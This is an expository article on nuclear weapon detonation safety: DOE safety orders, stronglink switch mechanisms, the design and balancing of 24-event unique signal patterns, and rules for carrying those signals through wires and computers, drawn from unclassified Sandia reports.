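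The current rule is in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), another order approved in August. A weapon's "safety theme" is the short statement of how isolation, incompatibility and inoperability keep it safe. When the theme is not intact, the order requires the facility or the work process to supply the missing protection. Managers must identify and document the energy sources in the work area and keep unauthorized ones unavailable. Equipment meant to apply energy to the weapon must have features that limit that energy to a known, safe level.

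Workers must also establish the condition of the weapon and its safety features as early as practicable. Until they do, or if they cannot, the order requires a demonstration that outside energy cannot reach the weapon or cannot affect it dangerously. They may not rely on the drawings alone to assume that the barrier is intact.

Much of this work takes place at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where the buildings provide part of the isolation. The reinforcing steel in the walls, roof and floor forms an imperfect Faraday cage around the weapon and the people working on it. Merewether and Chen (1993) studied direct lightning strikes on the plant in *Evaluation of the Electromagnetic Effects due to Direct Lightning* and measured the danger by the highest voltage between any two points in an assembly area. This difference matters more than the voltage at either point because it could cause a spark or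 drive current into a critical part of a weapon.

Ordinary machinery needs the same attention. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending February 6, 2026* (2026) describes powered equipment that precisely moves a nuclear explosive while workers take measurements. The plant's operator verifies, when qualifying the equipment and every year afterward, that the explosive will always be electrically isolated from the power source.

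These controls depend on a list of possible energy sources, and the exclusion region was supposed to make such a list less important. Relying on a list is more reasonable in a factory than in a plane crash, because factory managers decide what enters the room and can check it. But the protection then depends on managers doing this correctly, whereas an intact metal barrier protects a weapon without anyone having to act.

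### Replacing electricity with light

Designers can also make the critical parts respond to a less common form of energy. In direct optical initiation, optical fibres replace the electrical detonator cables and carry laser light that sets off the detonators. Lightning, static electricity and aircraft power could not fire such a detonator directly. Glass fibre does not conduct electricity, so an exposed fibre would not carry stray current the way an exposed metal cable would.

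The laser still needs electrical power. Mike Bowden of Los Alamos explains in Grant's article that a complete system includes the laser, its drive electronics, the fibres and the detonators. If an accident powered the electronics and fired the laser, the light would reach the detonators by the intended path. Designers would therefore still need a barrier and a gate, either before the laser or in the path of its light. Optical detonators would mainly protect against stray electricity that bypasses the gate. They would not stop an impact or a fire from setting off the explosive directly.

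Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that the idea had been in advanced development since 1991, and that engineers were evaluating it for upgrades to older weapons. In 2011 Donnell listed it among the safety technologies still evolving. By December 2021, Los Alamos had designed, made and tested several prototype optical detonators, but Bowden said they were meant to make explosive experiments safer and more efficient. None of these accounts reports an optical detonator in a stockpile weapon.

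The Department of Energy's 2026 order on surety calls for research into improvements beyond ENDS but does not name optical initiation in that requirement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a different approach, in which new materials help control signals and the transmission of power as an alternative to more complex mechanical safety systems. Sandia has tested the hardware on an experimental flight vehicle and reports promising results, but gives no figures for comparing it with a stronglink.

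## Stronglinks, the switches that pass energy through the barrier

Any 28-volt power that reached the motor of an early ready/safe switch could close the switch's contacts. A stronglink also contains motors or electromagnets that run on ordinary power, but a mechanism between them and the gate works like a combination lock. It keeps the gate shut unless the power arrives as the right series of pulses.

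### The parts of a stronglink

Plummer and Greenwood list four basic parts:

- the driver, which turns electrical pulses into motion;
- the pattern discriminator, which is the combination lock;
- the energy control element, which is the gate itself, such as a set of electrical contacts;
- the status monitor, which shows whether the device is safe or enabled, meaning open.

The driver usually consists of two solenoids, electromagnets that move a metal part when current flows through them. Each has its own circuit. A pulse to one is an A event, and a pulse to the other is a B event. *A Unidirectional Rotary Solenoid as Applied to Stronglinks*, written in 1988 by the Sandia engineer Kenderdine, explains that Sandia used rotary solenoids because they are easier to balance against sudden acceleration than ones that move in a straight line. In a crash, an unbalanced part might move without any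 current.

The status monitor helps crews and technicians but holds back no energy, and it can be wrong, as one bomb's indicator was at Goldsboro.

### What happens when a pulse arrives

In the magnetic stronglinks being made when Kenderdine wrote, a pulse turned the solenoid's rotor, and a small arm called a pawl caught the next tooth of a ratchet wheel. When the pulse ended, a spring returned the rotor and the pawl moved the wheel forward one position. A steady current from a crossed wire would therefore hold the rotor still without advancing the wheel.

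If the signal is correct, the pawl drives the wheel by pushing only on its shallow teeth. If the signal is wrong, the pawl drops into one of the deep "penalty" teeth and jams the wheel.

Kenderdine's own design, which is easier to follow, did the same job with two gears, one for A events and one for B events. Unlike ordinary meshing gears, these turned in the same direction, so their teeth moved towards each other where the gears met. The teeth were on four levels, and two teeth could collide only if they were on the same level. A catch on each gear kept it from turning back.

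Suppose that an invented signal begins with one A event followed by a B event. At the start, a tooth on the A gear stands in the way of a tooth on the B gear. Three things can happen:

- An A pulse arrives first, as it should. The A gear turns by one position and its tooth moves aside, so the B gear is free to turn on the next pulse.
- A B pulse arrives first. The B gear's tooth runs into the A gear's tooth. Neither gear can go forward, and the catches keep both from going back.
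- Two A pulses arrive before the B pulse. The second one brings another A tooth, on a different level, up against a B tooth, and the gears lock.

The remaining events work the same way. There are usually 24 events in all, and after the last one, the discriminator releases the gate and the stronglink opens.

Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the process to a maze in which nobody can walk backwards, so one step into a dead end is final. They also describe "non-events", inputs that neither advance the discriminator nor lock it. A pulse too weak to turn a solenoid would be one. Non-events add nothing to safety because the device can still advance afterwards.

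Kenderdine thought his gears would improve safety because at least one tooth always blocked the opposing gear. In the existing devices, the strength of the restraint varied with how deeply the pawl sat in the wheel. Budget cuts in October 1988 limited testing to bench runs of two prototypes, so there is little evidence for this improvement.

### Why some stronglinks allow another try

Most stronglinks are single-try devices. Once a wrong event has locked one, no electrical signal can free it, so someone has to reset it by hand. Technicians can still test a stronglink, because one that has opened correctly can be reset electrically.

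Permanent lockup is useful because electrical faults can last a long time. A damaged wire may touch another thousands of times, and if the device allowed repeated attempts, those contacts might eventually produce the right pattern. A single-try device locks permanently at the first wrong pulse. But a wrong pulse from faulty equipment can also disable a weapon that the crew needs, which is the always/never problem again.

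On some aircraft, a crew might send the signal to a bomb and then be ordered back to base, so the services wanted a way to make the bomb safe again in flight. According to Mueller and colleagues, this requirement led to the multiple-try stronglink. It responds to a third event, "reset", which returns the discriminator to the start even after a wrong event has locked it.

An accident could also produce the reset event and so begin another try. Mueller and colleagues therefore write that a multiple-try device can offer only "delay, not prevention". The chance that it opens by accident is roughly

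P(opens) = P(correct signal in one try) × number of tries,

where the number of tries is the duration of the fault divided by the time each try takes. Sandia's engineers assumed that a fault could exist when the crew loaded the weapon, go uncorrected for 30 days and operate the switch as fast as possible throughout.

If each try took ten seconds, an invented figure, there would be about 259,000 tries in 30 days. To be as safe as a single-try device, the multiple-try device would need a chance of opening per try about 259,000 times lower. Each event added to the signal can at best halve that chance, so this would take at least 18 more events. The MC2969, a multiple-try stronglink, uses 47 events, 23 more than usual. At best, those 23 extra events reduce the chance per try by a factor of about 8.4 million. Real accidents do not produce pulses like coin tosses, so the engineers needed a margin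 and had to choose the pattern with care.

Mueller and colleagues argue that accidentally opening the stronglink matters even if the next wrong pattern would close it again. The opening could cause a change elsewhere in the weapon that cut off all further signals, and designers had built in similar logic to make weapons more reliable.

Another solution is to keep the single-try stronglink and put an electronic memory in front of it. The memory holds the signal until the bomb has left the aircraft, and the crew can erase the signal if they turn back. This lets the stronglink lock permanently after an error. However, the weapon's electronics contain the complete signal during the flight, and a fault might release it early.

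### Intent and trajectory

A modern weapon typically has two stronglinks in series, each with its own signal, and energy has to pass through both. In the classic pairing, one is an intent stronglink and the other a trajectory stronglink.

An intent stronglink receives its signal directly from a person's action at a control panel, while a trajectory stronglink receives its signal from equipment that senses the conditions of launch or release, such as acceleration. Mueller and colleagues point out that the trajectory signal also depends on human intent, since somebody must decide to launch the missile or drop the bomb.

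The trajectory stronglink improves on the environmental sensing devices of the 1950s, in which the sensor closed the switch itself. Now the sensor causes other equipment to generate or release a unique signal, and stray power on the wires to the stronglink will not operate it.

However, an accident that reproduces the conditions of flight could make the equipment send the correct signal, and the stronglink would then open as designed. The breakup of the bomber at Goldsboro ran a bomb's arming sequence in much this way. Mueller and colleagues therefore set strict safety requirements for the sensed conditions and for the command that starts the flight. An intent stronglink does not depend on the environment, but a person could still send its signal by mistake. The trajectory stronglink gives some protection against that mistake, because a bomb still attached to its aircraft should not experience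 the conditions of release.

The W76-1, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, has a third device, a launch accelerometer. *Stronglinks*, an October 2013 article in Sandia Lab News, explains that the accelerometer closes several circuits only if the missile accelerates as it should. The missile then sends a signal that activates and powers the system. If an accident bypasses the accelerometer and supplies power, the two stronglinks still keep the battery from charging the capacitor that fires the detonators.

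### Contacts, pellets and magnets

Sandia developed the first generation of stronglinks in the early 1970s. It consisted of the MC2935, a trajectory stronglink, and the MC2969, an intent stronglink. Both used electrical contacts as gates.

Plummer and Greenwood identify two weaknesses in this generation. First, a high enough voltage could drive current across the gap between open contacts, a failure called high-voltage breakdown. Second, the weaklink, which was the capacitor in the firing set, was not always close to the stronglinks, so a local hot spot in a fire could damage a stronglink before the capacitor failed.

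The second generation followed in the early 1980s. Engineers mainly wanted better safety, but they also wanted simpler mechanisms with fewer parts, which would cost less and work more reliably. They produced two quite different devices.

Lawrence Livermore's detonator stronglink protects against stray energy on the detonator cables. Its gate is a small pellet of explosive that normally carries the detonation from the detonator to the main charge. In the safe position, the pellet is out of line, so if the detonator fires, the explosion should stop before it reaches the main charge. The pellet is also the weaklink for heat, so in this device the part that must fail early is inside the stronglink. Two weapons used this stronglink, each with an electrical-contact stronglink in the firing set.

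The magnetic stronglink deals with high-voltage breakdown. It uses a transformer, in which a changing current in one coil of wire produces a magnetic field that drives a current in a second coil, with no wire connecting the two. Sandia's engineers put one coil outside the exclusion region, the other inside, and the gate in the gap between them.

In Kenderdine's version, the gate is a disc of layered copper and steel that blocks the magnetic field. The disc has windows of ferrite, a magnetic material similar to a ceramic. After the correct signal, the disc turns until the windows line up with the two halves of the transformer, and energy can pass. No wire has to cross the barrier, so lightning has one fewer path into the region. Plummer and Greenwood claim only that the device keeps out "any substantial energy" in extreme conditions.

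The ferrite windows cracked during grinding, and Kenderdine reported that too few came out usable. Sandia was studying other materials, but weapons with magnetic stronglinks were already in production.

These devices address different problems, and the newer ones did not replace electrical contacts. The W76-1, which went into production in 2006, has one electrical stronglink and one magnetic one.

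By 1998 the main problem was size, because the oldest weapons in the stockpile had no unique-signal stronglinks and their firing sets had no room for any. Conventional machining could make features down to about 200 microns (a fifth of a millimetre), with an error of up to 50 microns in a part's outline. At that scale the error is up to a quarter of the feature's size, and loose or badly fitting teeth become a serious problem.

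Plummer and Greenwood describe two ways to make the parts smaller. One is LIGA, a German process that forms metal parts in moulds and can reproduce features to within 2 microns. The other is silicon micromachining, which builds complete mechanisms in layers, as a chip factory builds circuits, so nobody has to assemble them. The silicon parts are only a few microns thick, which made it difficult to find a gate they could operate. Light was the most promising form of energy, and Sandia was developing a device in which a tiny mirror would pop up to direct a beam. This was development work, and Plummer and Greenwood do not report its use in any weapon. In 2013 workers were still assembling stronglink parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

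### Why the lock is made of metal

Sandia's engineers kept stronglinks mechanical, although an electronic circuit could recognize a series of 24 events far more cheaply than gears could. Plummer and Greenwood say the engineers chose mechanical devices for their "predictable and deterministic nature". Sandia Lab News gives the same reason and adds that the predictability matters in an accident.

Mueller and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the controls a person uses to send the signal. They advise against relying on circuits or computer algorithms to detect and block an accidental signal, because an accident may cause those circuits to malfunction.

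A steel tooth physically blocks a gear without needing power, and it keeps doing so until it moves or breaks. An electronic lock would compare the incoming signal with a stored pattern and then send a voltage to open the gate. In a burned circuit, that voltage could come from somewhere else and open the gate without any comparison. Sandia's tests on circuit boards had already shown that heat can create paths for such stray voltage.

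Metal parts are not simple to design, though. In some of Sandia's development units, the solenoid's rotor bounced off its stop and sometimes moved the ratchet twice for one pulse. Engineers had to damp the wheel to prevent this. According to *Stronglinks*, the electrical device in the W76-1 has 180 different parts and 250 pieces in all. Its designers have to identify the parts critical to nuclear safety and understand exactly how the factory makes them.

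Engineers can calculate how a stronglink's mechanism will move and then check the calculation. *Design and simulation of a unique signal mechanism* (1982) compares a computer simulation of one such device with experimental data. More than 40 years later, Massey, Grange and colleagues used commercial engineering software for the same general purpose in *Evaluation of Unique Signal Stronglink Performance with Simcenter 3D and HEEDS*.

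The argument for mechanical discriminators is based on experience with damaged circuits and on engineering judgement. None of these accounts reports an experiment that exposed mechanical and electronic discriminators to the same fires and crashes.

### Stronglinks in the current stockpile

According to an article in Sandia Lab News, the Kansas City Plant, which makes non-nuclear parts, had built its 1,000th stronglink for the W76-1 by October 2013. The article said that the modernization programmes for the B61 bomb and the W88, another submarine missile warhead, would also include stronglinks.

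Both programmes have since finished production. Sandia News dates the first production unit of the modernized W88's firing subsystem, the part that houses the stronglinks in the W76-1, to the 2019 fiscal year. The factory in Texas completed the last W88 of this version, called Alteration 370, in November 2025, according to a Sandia release in Seapower's *As W88 Warhead production ends, Sandia looks to next phase* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) reported that the last B61-12 and the first B61-13, a newer version of the bomb, were produced within the same year. Its announcement covers production and ageing parts but does not mention stronglinks, so the evidence that these weapons contain them is the plan from 2013.

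NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) includes three more warheads: the W80-4 for a new cruise missile, the W87-1 for land-based missiles and the W93 for submarines. Salem (2026) reports in *W80-5 “just came up,” will go on SLCM-N, weapons directors say* that in January 2026 officials also discussed a W80-5 for a sea-launched cruise missile, on a "more aggressive schedule".

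Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear components of the W80-4. It had already put the warhead through fuel-fire safety tests when Sandia Lab News (2023) reported that the programme was entering production engineering. The report does not describe the stronglinks or specify which generation of device the warhead will use.

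## Designing a signal that an accident will not produce

A stronglink opens whenever it receives the right series of pulses, whether they come from a crew member or a damaged cable. Sandia's engineers therefore had to find a series that damaged equipment is very unlikely to produce. The signals are usually unclassified. The engineers did not rely on secrecy because it can stop a person from sending the series but does not prevent a short circuit from producing it.

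### Event, format and pattern

In *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, which they completed from a draft by Curt Mueller, Spray and Cooper give three ordinary words exact meanings:

- An event is one independent step in the signal. It conveys a single choice between two possibilities, A and B.
- A format is the physical form of an event. A short pulse of 28 volts might count as A, for example, and a long one as B.
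- The pattern is the order in which the events arrive.

Only the pattern, not the format, is critical to safety. Engineers may convert an event from a digital message to a voltage pulse on its way to the weapon, and a stronglink may accept a wide range of pulses as an A. Engineers do not try to stop an accident from producing single events, because stray power on the wires can easily do that. If a crash connected an aircraft's voice circuit to the stronglink, the stronglink would respond only to how long someone held down the microphone key, so a spoken "yes" or "no" could count as the same short pulse.

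The protection comes entirely from the order of the events. In the maze with no way back, each event gives the direction to take at one fork. A maze with 24 forks has 2²⁴ possible routes, or about 16.8 million, and only one leads out. An accident would have one chance in 16.8 million of opening the stronglink only if the direction at each fork were as random as the toss of a fair coin.

### Why engineers cannot assume equal chances

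In a damaged weapon, the order of the wires in a cable, the layout of a circuit board, the choice of materials and the programming of a computer can each make one kind of pulse more common than the other. Nobody knows these tendencies for every part of a weapon system. Finding them out would be prohibitively expensive, and the work would have to be repeated after every modification. The designer therefore has to choose a pattern that is improbable in an accident whatever the tendencies are.

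Spray and Cooper begin with a bad pattern, 23 A events followed by one B. Let p be the probability that any event is an A, and suppose for now that no event depends on the ones before it. The probability of getting the whole pattern is

P = p²³ × (1 − p).

If A and B are equally likely, p is ½ and P is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. But if A occurs 23 times in 24, then

P = (23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

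which is about one in 64. The pattern is the same, but it has become some 260,000 times more likely. A fault that nearly always produces short pulses would have this kind of bias.

No law of physics limits p in an accident, so the engineers judge each pattern by its worst-case value of p. They assume only that an accident could be that bad.

### Balancing the events

When events are independent, the worst value of p is the proportion of As in the pattern. For the pattern above, that is 23/24. A pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs behaves much better:

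P = p¹² × (1 − p)¹² = [p(1 − p)]¹².

Since p(1 − p) equals ¼ − (p − ½)², it is at most ¼, so P is at most (¼)¹², which is again 2⁻²⁴. A fair coin is now the worst case, and any bias makes the pattern less likely. If 90 per cent of the events are As, for instance, P falls to about 3 in 10 trillion.

Spray and Cooper call this property event-wise balance. Engineers who choose a pattern with this property don't have to assume that accidents are random. As long as the events are independent, no accident is more likely to produce the pattern than a random one.

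Without independence, balance can even be a slight disadvantage. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002), a supplement to the earlier report, considers equipment that tends to produce equal numbers of two values. If it always produced exactly 12 As and 12 Bs in random order, there would be only about 2.7 million possible patterns. The chance of producing the right one would be 3.7 in 10 million, about six times higher than with a fair coin. This is a small loss compared with the factor of 260,000 for the unbalanced pattern.

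### Balancing the pairs

An alternating pattern, ABABAB..., also has 12 As and 12 Bs, but a live wire swinging back and forth between two others could produce it. Each event would then depend on the one before, so a calculation that assumes independent events would underestimate the risk.

Engineers describe this kind of dependence with conditional probabilities. P(B|A) is the probability that the next event is a B, given that the last one was an A. For the swinging wire, P(B|A) and P(A|B) are both 1, so the first event determines the rest of the pattern.

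To find the worst case, the engineer counts the pairs of neighbouring events in the pattern. Let AA be the number of times an A follows an A, AB the number of times a B follows an A, and so on. The most dangerous source is one whose conditional probabilities match these proportions. Spray and Cooper give the resulting maximum as

P_calc = (AA/(AA+AB))^AA × (AB/(AA+AB))^AB × (BA/(BA+BB))^BA × (BB/(BA+BB))^BB.

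A pair that never occurs contributes a factor of 1. The alternating pattern has 12 AB pairs, 11 BA pairs and no others, so every factor is 1 and the pattern scores 1.0, the worst possible result.

Their balanced example has the pair counts AA 6, AB 6, BA 5 and BB 6. One count has to be lower because 24 events form only 23 pairs. The score is

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1.2 in 10 million. This is twice the figure for a fair coin, but nearly all of the difference arises because the formula leaves out the probability of the first event. A source with the worst possible one-step memory therefore does hardly better than chance. Spray and Cooper call this second property pair-wise balance.

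The same calculation shows why signals use only two kinds of event. Cooper compares the four-event pattern ABCD, drawn from four kinds, with the eight-event pattern ABBBABAA, drawn from two. If all events are independent and equally likely, each pattern has a probability of one in 256. But in ABCD no letter has more than one successor, so a source that always goes from A to B, B to C and C to D produces the pattern whenever it starts with A, which gives a probability of one in four. The worst case for the two-kind pattern is one in 216, because A and B are each followed sometimes by A and sometimes by B, and a source whose next event depends only on the last one cannot reliably reproduce that.

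### Regularity that the formula misses

Consider the pattern ABBA repeated six times. It is event-wise balanced and pair-wise balanced, and it gets the same score as the good example:

| Pattern of 24 events | A and B equally likely | Worst case, independent events | Worst case, each event depends on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 As, then one B | 6 in 100 million | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| AB repeated | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 1.0 |
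| ABBA repeated | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 1.2 in 10 million |
| Balanced example | 6 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million | 1.2 in 10 million |

However, repeating ABBA is a poor choice, because a source whose output depended on the last two events could produce the whole pattern once it had started. The next event is always B after AB or AA, and always A after BB or BA.

Engineers could go on to balance groups of three events, and Cooper gives a pattern that does. Sandia has not made this a goal. Dependence takes many forms besides a longer memory, and patterns balanced to this degree tend to be easier to generate by simple computation. Spray and Cooper instead add rules based on how natural processes and faulty equipment tend to behave:

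- No more than four identical events may come in a row, because natural processes tend to continue once they have begun. A limit of three would have made the other rules much harder to meet.
- The As and Bs should form different groupings. For example, the number of As standing alone should differ from the number of Bs standing alone. A faulty device then has to produce the two kinds of event in different ways.
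- Repeated strings should be short, with a limit of about six events. Otherwise a device that had produced part of the pattern by chance could produce much more of it by repeating itself. Strings that recur backwards, or with the As and Bs exchanged, also count as repeats.
- The pattern should not be periodic, or symmetrical from end to end.

The last rule needs a separate check, because a pattern can pass all the numerical tests and still have a rhythm that anyone can see. Spray and Cooper give an example that repeats three As and then three Bs, with just two events changed.

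Computer programs sort through all 16.8 million patterns. Hundreds pass the numerical tests, and only tens of those pass the remaining tests. According to Cooper, weapons can use fewer than two dozen, because engineers also exclude patterns that are too similar to each other.

Experienced staff then review the candidates and may reject one merely because it makes them uncomfortable. Cooper recalls Mueller's analogy that someone who finds and removes three cockroaches from the kitchen floor should not assume the house has no more. A pattern that passes every known test may likewise have a weakness that nobody has thought to test for.

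Cooper constructs an example to show that a sequence can look random and still be easy for ordinary electronics to make. His pattern is balanced in both events and pairs, and it does about as well as the real patterns on several standard measures of randomness. Yet a five-stage shift register, a very common circuit used to generate random-looking bits, reproduces 23 of its 24 events. The pattern does contain five Bs in a row, so the rules' limit of four would have excluded it.

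For training and routine tests, Spray and Cooper reverse the rules and recommend ABB repeated eight times, which is unbalanced and obviously periodic. Part of a complex weapon system might capture a test signal and still hold it when a live weapon is connected. This does no harm if no stronglink accepts the signal.

### Why 24 events

Sandia wanted each of a weapon's two safety subsystems, which have separate stronglinks and signals, to have a probability of failing in an accident below one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. This limit covers every way a subsystem could fail, including a crushed gate or a torn barrier. Engineers can reduce the risk from the signal by adding events to it, but they have no such easy way to make metal survive a crash, so they wanted the signal to contribute almost nothing to the total risk.

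A balanced pattern of 24 events has a probability of 1.2 in 10 million. Spray and Cooper wanted a margin for weaknesses they had not recognized, and judged that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in this probability would be tolerable. At the upper end, the probability would be 1.2 in 10,000, about an eighth of the looser limit but slightly above the stricter one. A balanced pattern of 20 events would have a probability of about 2 in a million, and the same thousandfold increase would raise it to 2 in 1,000, above both limits.

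This arithmetic explains why the signal needs more than 20 events, but not why it has 24. Cooper notes that engineers use a multiple of four, which makes it easier to balance events and pairs. Spray and Cooper acknowledge that the number also rests on engineering judgement, including an allowance for hardware problems. They say it has proved "prudent and adequate" but cite no accident data to support this.

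### Longer patterns for multiple-try devices

A multiple-try stronglink needs a longer pattern than a single-try one because a persistent fault can reset it and try again. Each try takes as long as the device needs to accept a reset and one complete pattern. In a made-up example where that takes ten seconds, a fault lasting 30 days could make about 259,000 tries.

Although the MC2969's pattern has 23 more events than usual, Cooper calculates its score as 7.8 in a billion, only about 16 times better than that of a balanced pattern of 24 events. The extra events would be more than enough if A and B were equally likely, but the pattern is far from balanced. A balanced pattern of 28 events would score as well as the MC2969's. Cooper attributes the choice of pattern to the operational constraints of the time.

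Multiplying this score by 259,000 tries gives a probability of about 0.002, twice the looser limit for a subsystem. The calculation shows that extra events add much less protection when the pattern is unbalanced. It is not an estimate of the real risk, because the speed is invented and the fault is assumed to have exactly the worst bias and to last a whole month.

### Signals the engineers rejected

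Spray and Cooper also describe several simpler ideas that Sandia considered and dropped. They explain the faults in each so that later designers will not try them again.

In the early 1970s, engineers considered a "forbidden format", an electrical waveform or digital code that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used. They would publish it with a warning not to build it into anything. However, they could not identify a signal that no designer would ever want to use. They would also have had to analyze and control every part of the weapon system to make sure that damage could not create the signal.

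Precision timing would have used two pulses separated by an exact interval. Stray pulses would rarely match that interval if their spacing were random, but their spacing depends on the design of many components and changes whenever someone modifies the system. One ordinary component might happen to produce the right interval every time.

With parallel inputs, pulses would have had to arrive on separate wires in the correct order. Ten wires can deliver ten pulses in about 3.6 million orders. In every one of them, each pulse occurs only once and so has only one successor, which gives a score of 1.0 under the formula. This score means that the design provides no protection if some feature of the wiring favours the correct order. It does not mean that an accident is likely to produce that order, since all the others score the same. To rule out such a feature, engineers would have had to control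 every cable between the crew and the weapon.

The fourth idea was to use a commercial stepper motor, which turns in fixed steps, as the discriminator. A motor with four steps per revolution would have had to turn 12 times, so the signal would have been ABCD repeated 12 times. That signal has 48 events, twice as many as the one Sandia adopted, and it also scores 1.0. Any device that produced the four pulses in rotation would open the gate.

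In all four designs, a single unlucky feature of the equipment could produce the entire signal. Sandia's signal is instead a sequence of 24 events, each either A or B. A fault will easily produce one event, but it is hard for a fault to produce all 24 in the right order.

### How far to trust the figure

Spray and Cooper warn that P_calc "should not be considered an absolute measure of actual probabilities", and that real threats may be greater. The formula is useful for comparing patterns, but it covers only sources in which each event depends on the one before, and it does not estimate how often accidents create such sources. The abstract of Sandia National Laboratories' 1988 report *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* goes further and calls a probabilistic assessment of accidental generation "deceptive". That probability depends on what else is travelling along the same communication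 channel, and analysts often neglect this dependence.

Cooper roughly estimates the chance that an accident will produce a modern pattern at between 1.2 in 10 million and 2.5 in 100,000. The upper figure allows for other forms of dependence and is still a quarter of the stricter limit for a subsystem. However, it comes from a rule of thumb based on models of dependence, not from data on how damaged weapons have behaved.

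Cooper uses two bent coins to explain why better mathematics cannot fill this gap. Suppose nobody knows how the coins are bent, and an analyst treats every possible bias as equally likely. The calculation then gives an average chance of exactly one in four that both coins land heads, but that precision comes from the assumption. Nothing the analyst knows rules out that someone rolled up the coins so that they always land heads. Cooper also tries methods without such an assumption, but if the probability of each event is completely unknown, they place the probability of the whole signal anywhere between zero and one, which is no help in meeting a numerical limit.

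Cooper, Johnston and colleagues returned to the mathematics of the signals in *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (2003). According to the summary published by Sandia National Laboratories, they found that some engineered properties of the patterns correspond to Markov models, which describe processes whose next step depends only on their present state. This supports the reasoning behind pair-wise balance, but the evidence comes from models rather than accidents.

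No pattern is safe against every possible source. Cooper shows that three regular oscillations, added together and sampled 24 times, can reproduce a modern pattern exactly. He chose the oscillations to fit, so this shows that such a source is possible, not that an accident is likely to create one. Still, a well-chosen pattern is not enough, so engineers also have to make sure that each event travels to the stronglink separately.

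## Carrying the signal through wires and computers

The unique signal may pass through switches, cables and several computers on its way from the control panel to the stronglink. Mueller and colleagues call all this equipment the communication channel. An accident can burn or short-circuit any part of it, and engineers cannot predict what the damaged parts will do.

The main benefit of the unique signal is that only the device where the operator enters it and the stronglink in the weapon must behave predictably in an accident. The equipment between them has to work only in normal conditions. If damage makes this equipment produce a stream of As and Bs, the stronglink will almost certainly lock, because they are very unlikely to arrive in the right order. Engineers can therefore change an aircraft's computers without having to find out how the new ones behave in a fire.

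This works only if the channel contains no information about the pattern. Suppose a computer stored all 24 events together to send them quickly. A single fault that made it send its memory contents would then open the stronglink, and the probabilities calculated for 24 separate events would no longer apply.

### Three rules for the channel

Mueller and colleagues give three rules for what they call a "no knowledge" channel:

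1. Send each event individually.
2. Store no knowledge of the correct pattern anywhere in the channel.
3. Process every event in the same way.

The first rule allows only one event in the channel at a time. A single fault can then produce only one event, and damaged equipment cannot reorder events because the channel never holds two.

Cooper explains the rule with an analogy from his colleague Stan Spray. Someone wants to send the word "Albuquerque" by telephone as a critical message, but a crossed line might deliver the same word from a stranger's conversation. If the receiver expects eleven calls with one letter in each, the lines would have to cross eleven times and deliver the right letter each time to produce the message by accident.

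Cooper also compares the two methods to spinning a wheel. If the wheel has four sectors and one is the correct message, a single spin may be very likely to land on it, because the wheel may be unbalanced or the sectors unequal. If the wheel instead has two sectors, A and B, the correct message can be A on the first spin and B on the second. As with any balanced pattern of independent events, the probability of getting it by chance is highest when the wheel is fair, and even then it is only one in four. Sending the events separately doesn't guarantee that they are independent, though, so the pattern still needs the balanced pairs described earlier.

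The second rule prevents two kinds of failure. A stored copy of the pattern could become an accidental source of the signal. It could also act as a filter. If equipment in the channel blocks events that do not match the stored pattern, the wrong events never reach the stronglink and cannot lock it. An engineer might add such a filter as a precaution and make the weapon less safe. As a test, Mueller and colleagues suggest asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part of the channel that would need changing contains some information about the present one.

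The third rule forbids equipment in the channel from counting events or labelling them with their position. If events were numbered, a memory might sort them and so put a scrambled signal into the correct order. Equipment that counted could also treat the fifth event differently from the sixth, which would be another way of storing part of the pattern.

Designers of digital systems may still want to send each event more than once for reliability, and the receiver must then tell a repeat from a new event. One extra bit is enough if the sender flips it for each new event and the receiver ignores any message in which it has not changed.

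### From a wire to a computer

The simplest channel is a single wire, with a return, that carries short and long 28-volt pulses. It satisfies the rules because of basic physics. Two pulses cannot travel along it as separate signals at the same moment, and a later pulse cannot overtake an earlier one. A plain wire also cannot store a pattern or count.

A computer can store, count and rearrange events, so designers have to restrict what it does with them. By the mid-1980s it was clear that aircraft would communicate with weapons digitally. According to Cooper, the aircraft's computers used words of up to 32 bits, and one message could contain many words. All 24 events would have fitted into a single word, and communications engineers were tempted to pack several events together.

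Sandia reviewed the question at length, and in September 1989 three of its directors wrote that the events of each intent signal had to travel "as one event per message". They wanted to keep the number of safety-critical components small and avoid having to analyze how the communication system would perform in an accident.

A computer in the channel may therefore act only as a translator. It receives one event, perhaps as a digital message, and sends it on in another form, such as a voltage pulse, before it accepts the next. Mueller and colleagues state the general principle that the largest unit the equipment processes at once may represent only one event. They apply it to three kinds of unit:

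- **Computer words.** A processor can fetch a whole word in one operation. If the word contained several events, one fault could fetch them all from a memory location where another program had stored them for an unrelated purpose. Putting each event in its own byte does not help, because the processor can still handle the whole word at once.
- **Bus messages.** A bus is a line shared by several devices, and each message on it carries an address. If one message could contain the whole signal, a device might mistakenly accept a message intended for another device and pass on the complete pattern. Sending 24 short messages instead of one has little effect on a fast bus.
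- **Encryption blocks.** Some channels encrypt their data for security, scrambling a group of words together as a block. Each block may therefore contain only one event. Encryption does nothing to make the signal safer in an accident.

Designers may also use error correction, in which extra bits let the receiver repair a garbled message. If they apply it to one event at a time, several different garbled words may count as an A, which is harmless because the stronglink already accepts a range of pulses as an A. But they must not encrypt or error-correct the pattern as a whole, because that would involve processing many events together.

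Some error correction uses a lookup table, which lists the repaired form of each garbled input. Such a table is dangerous if it has separate entries for each position in the sequence. It could turn the first unreadable input into the correct first event, the second into the correct second event, and so on, so twenty-four bursts of noise could produce the complete signal.

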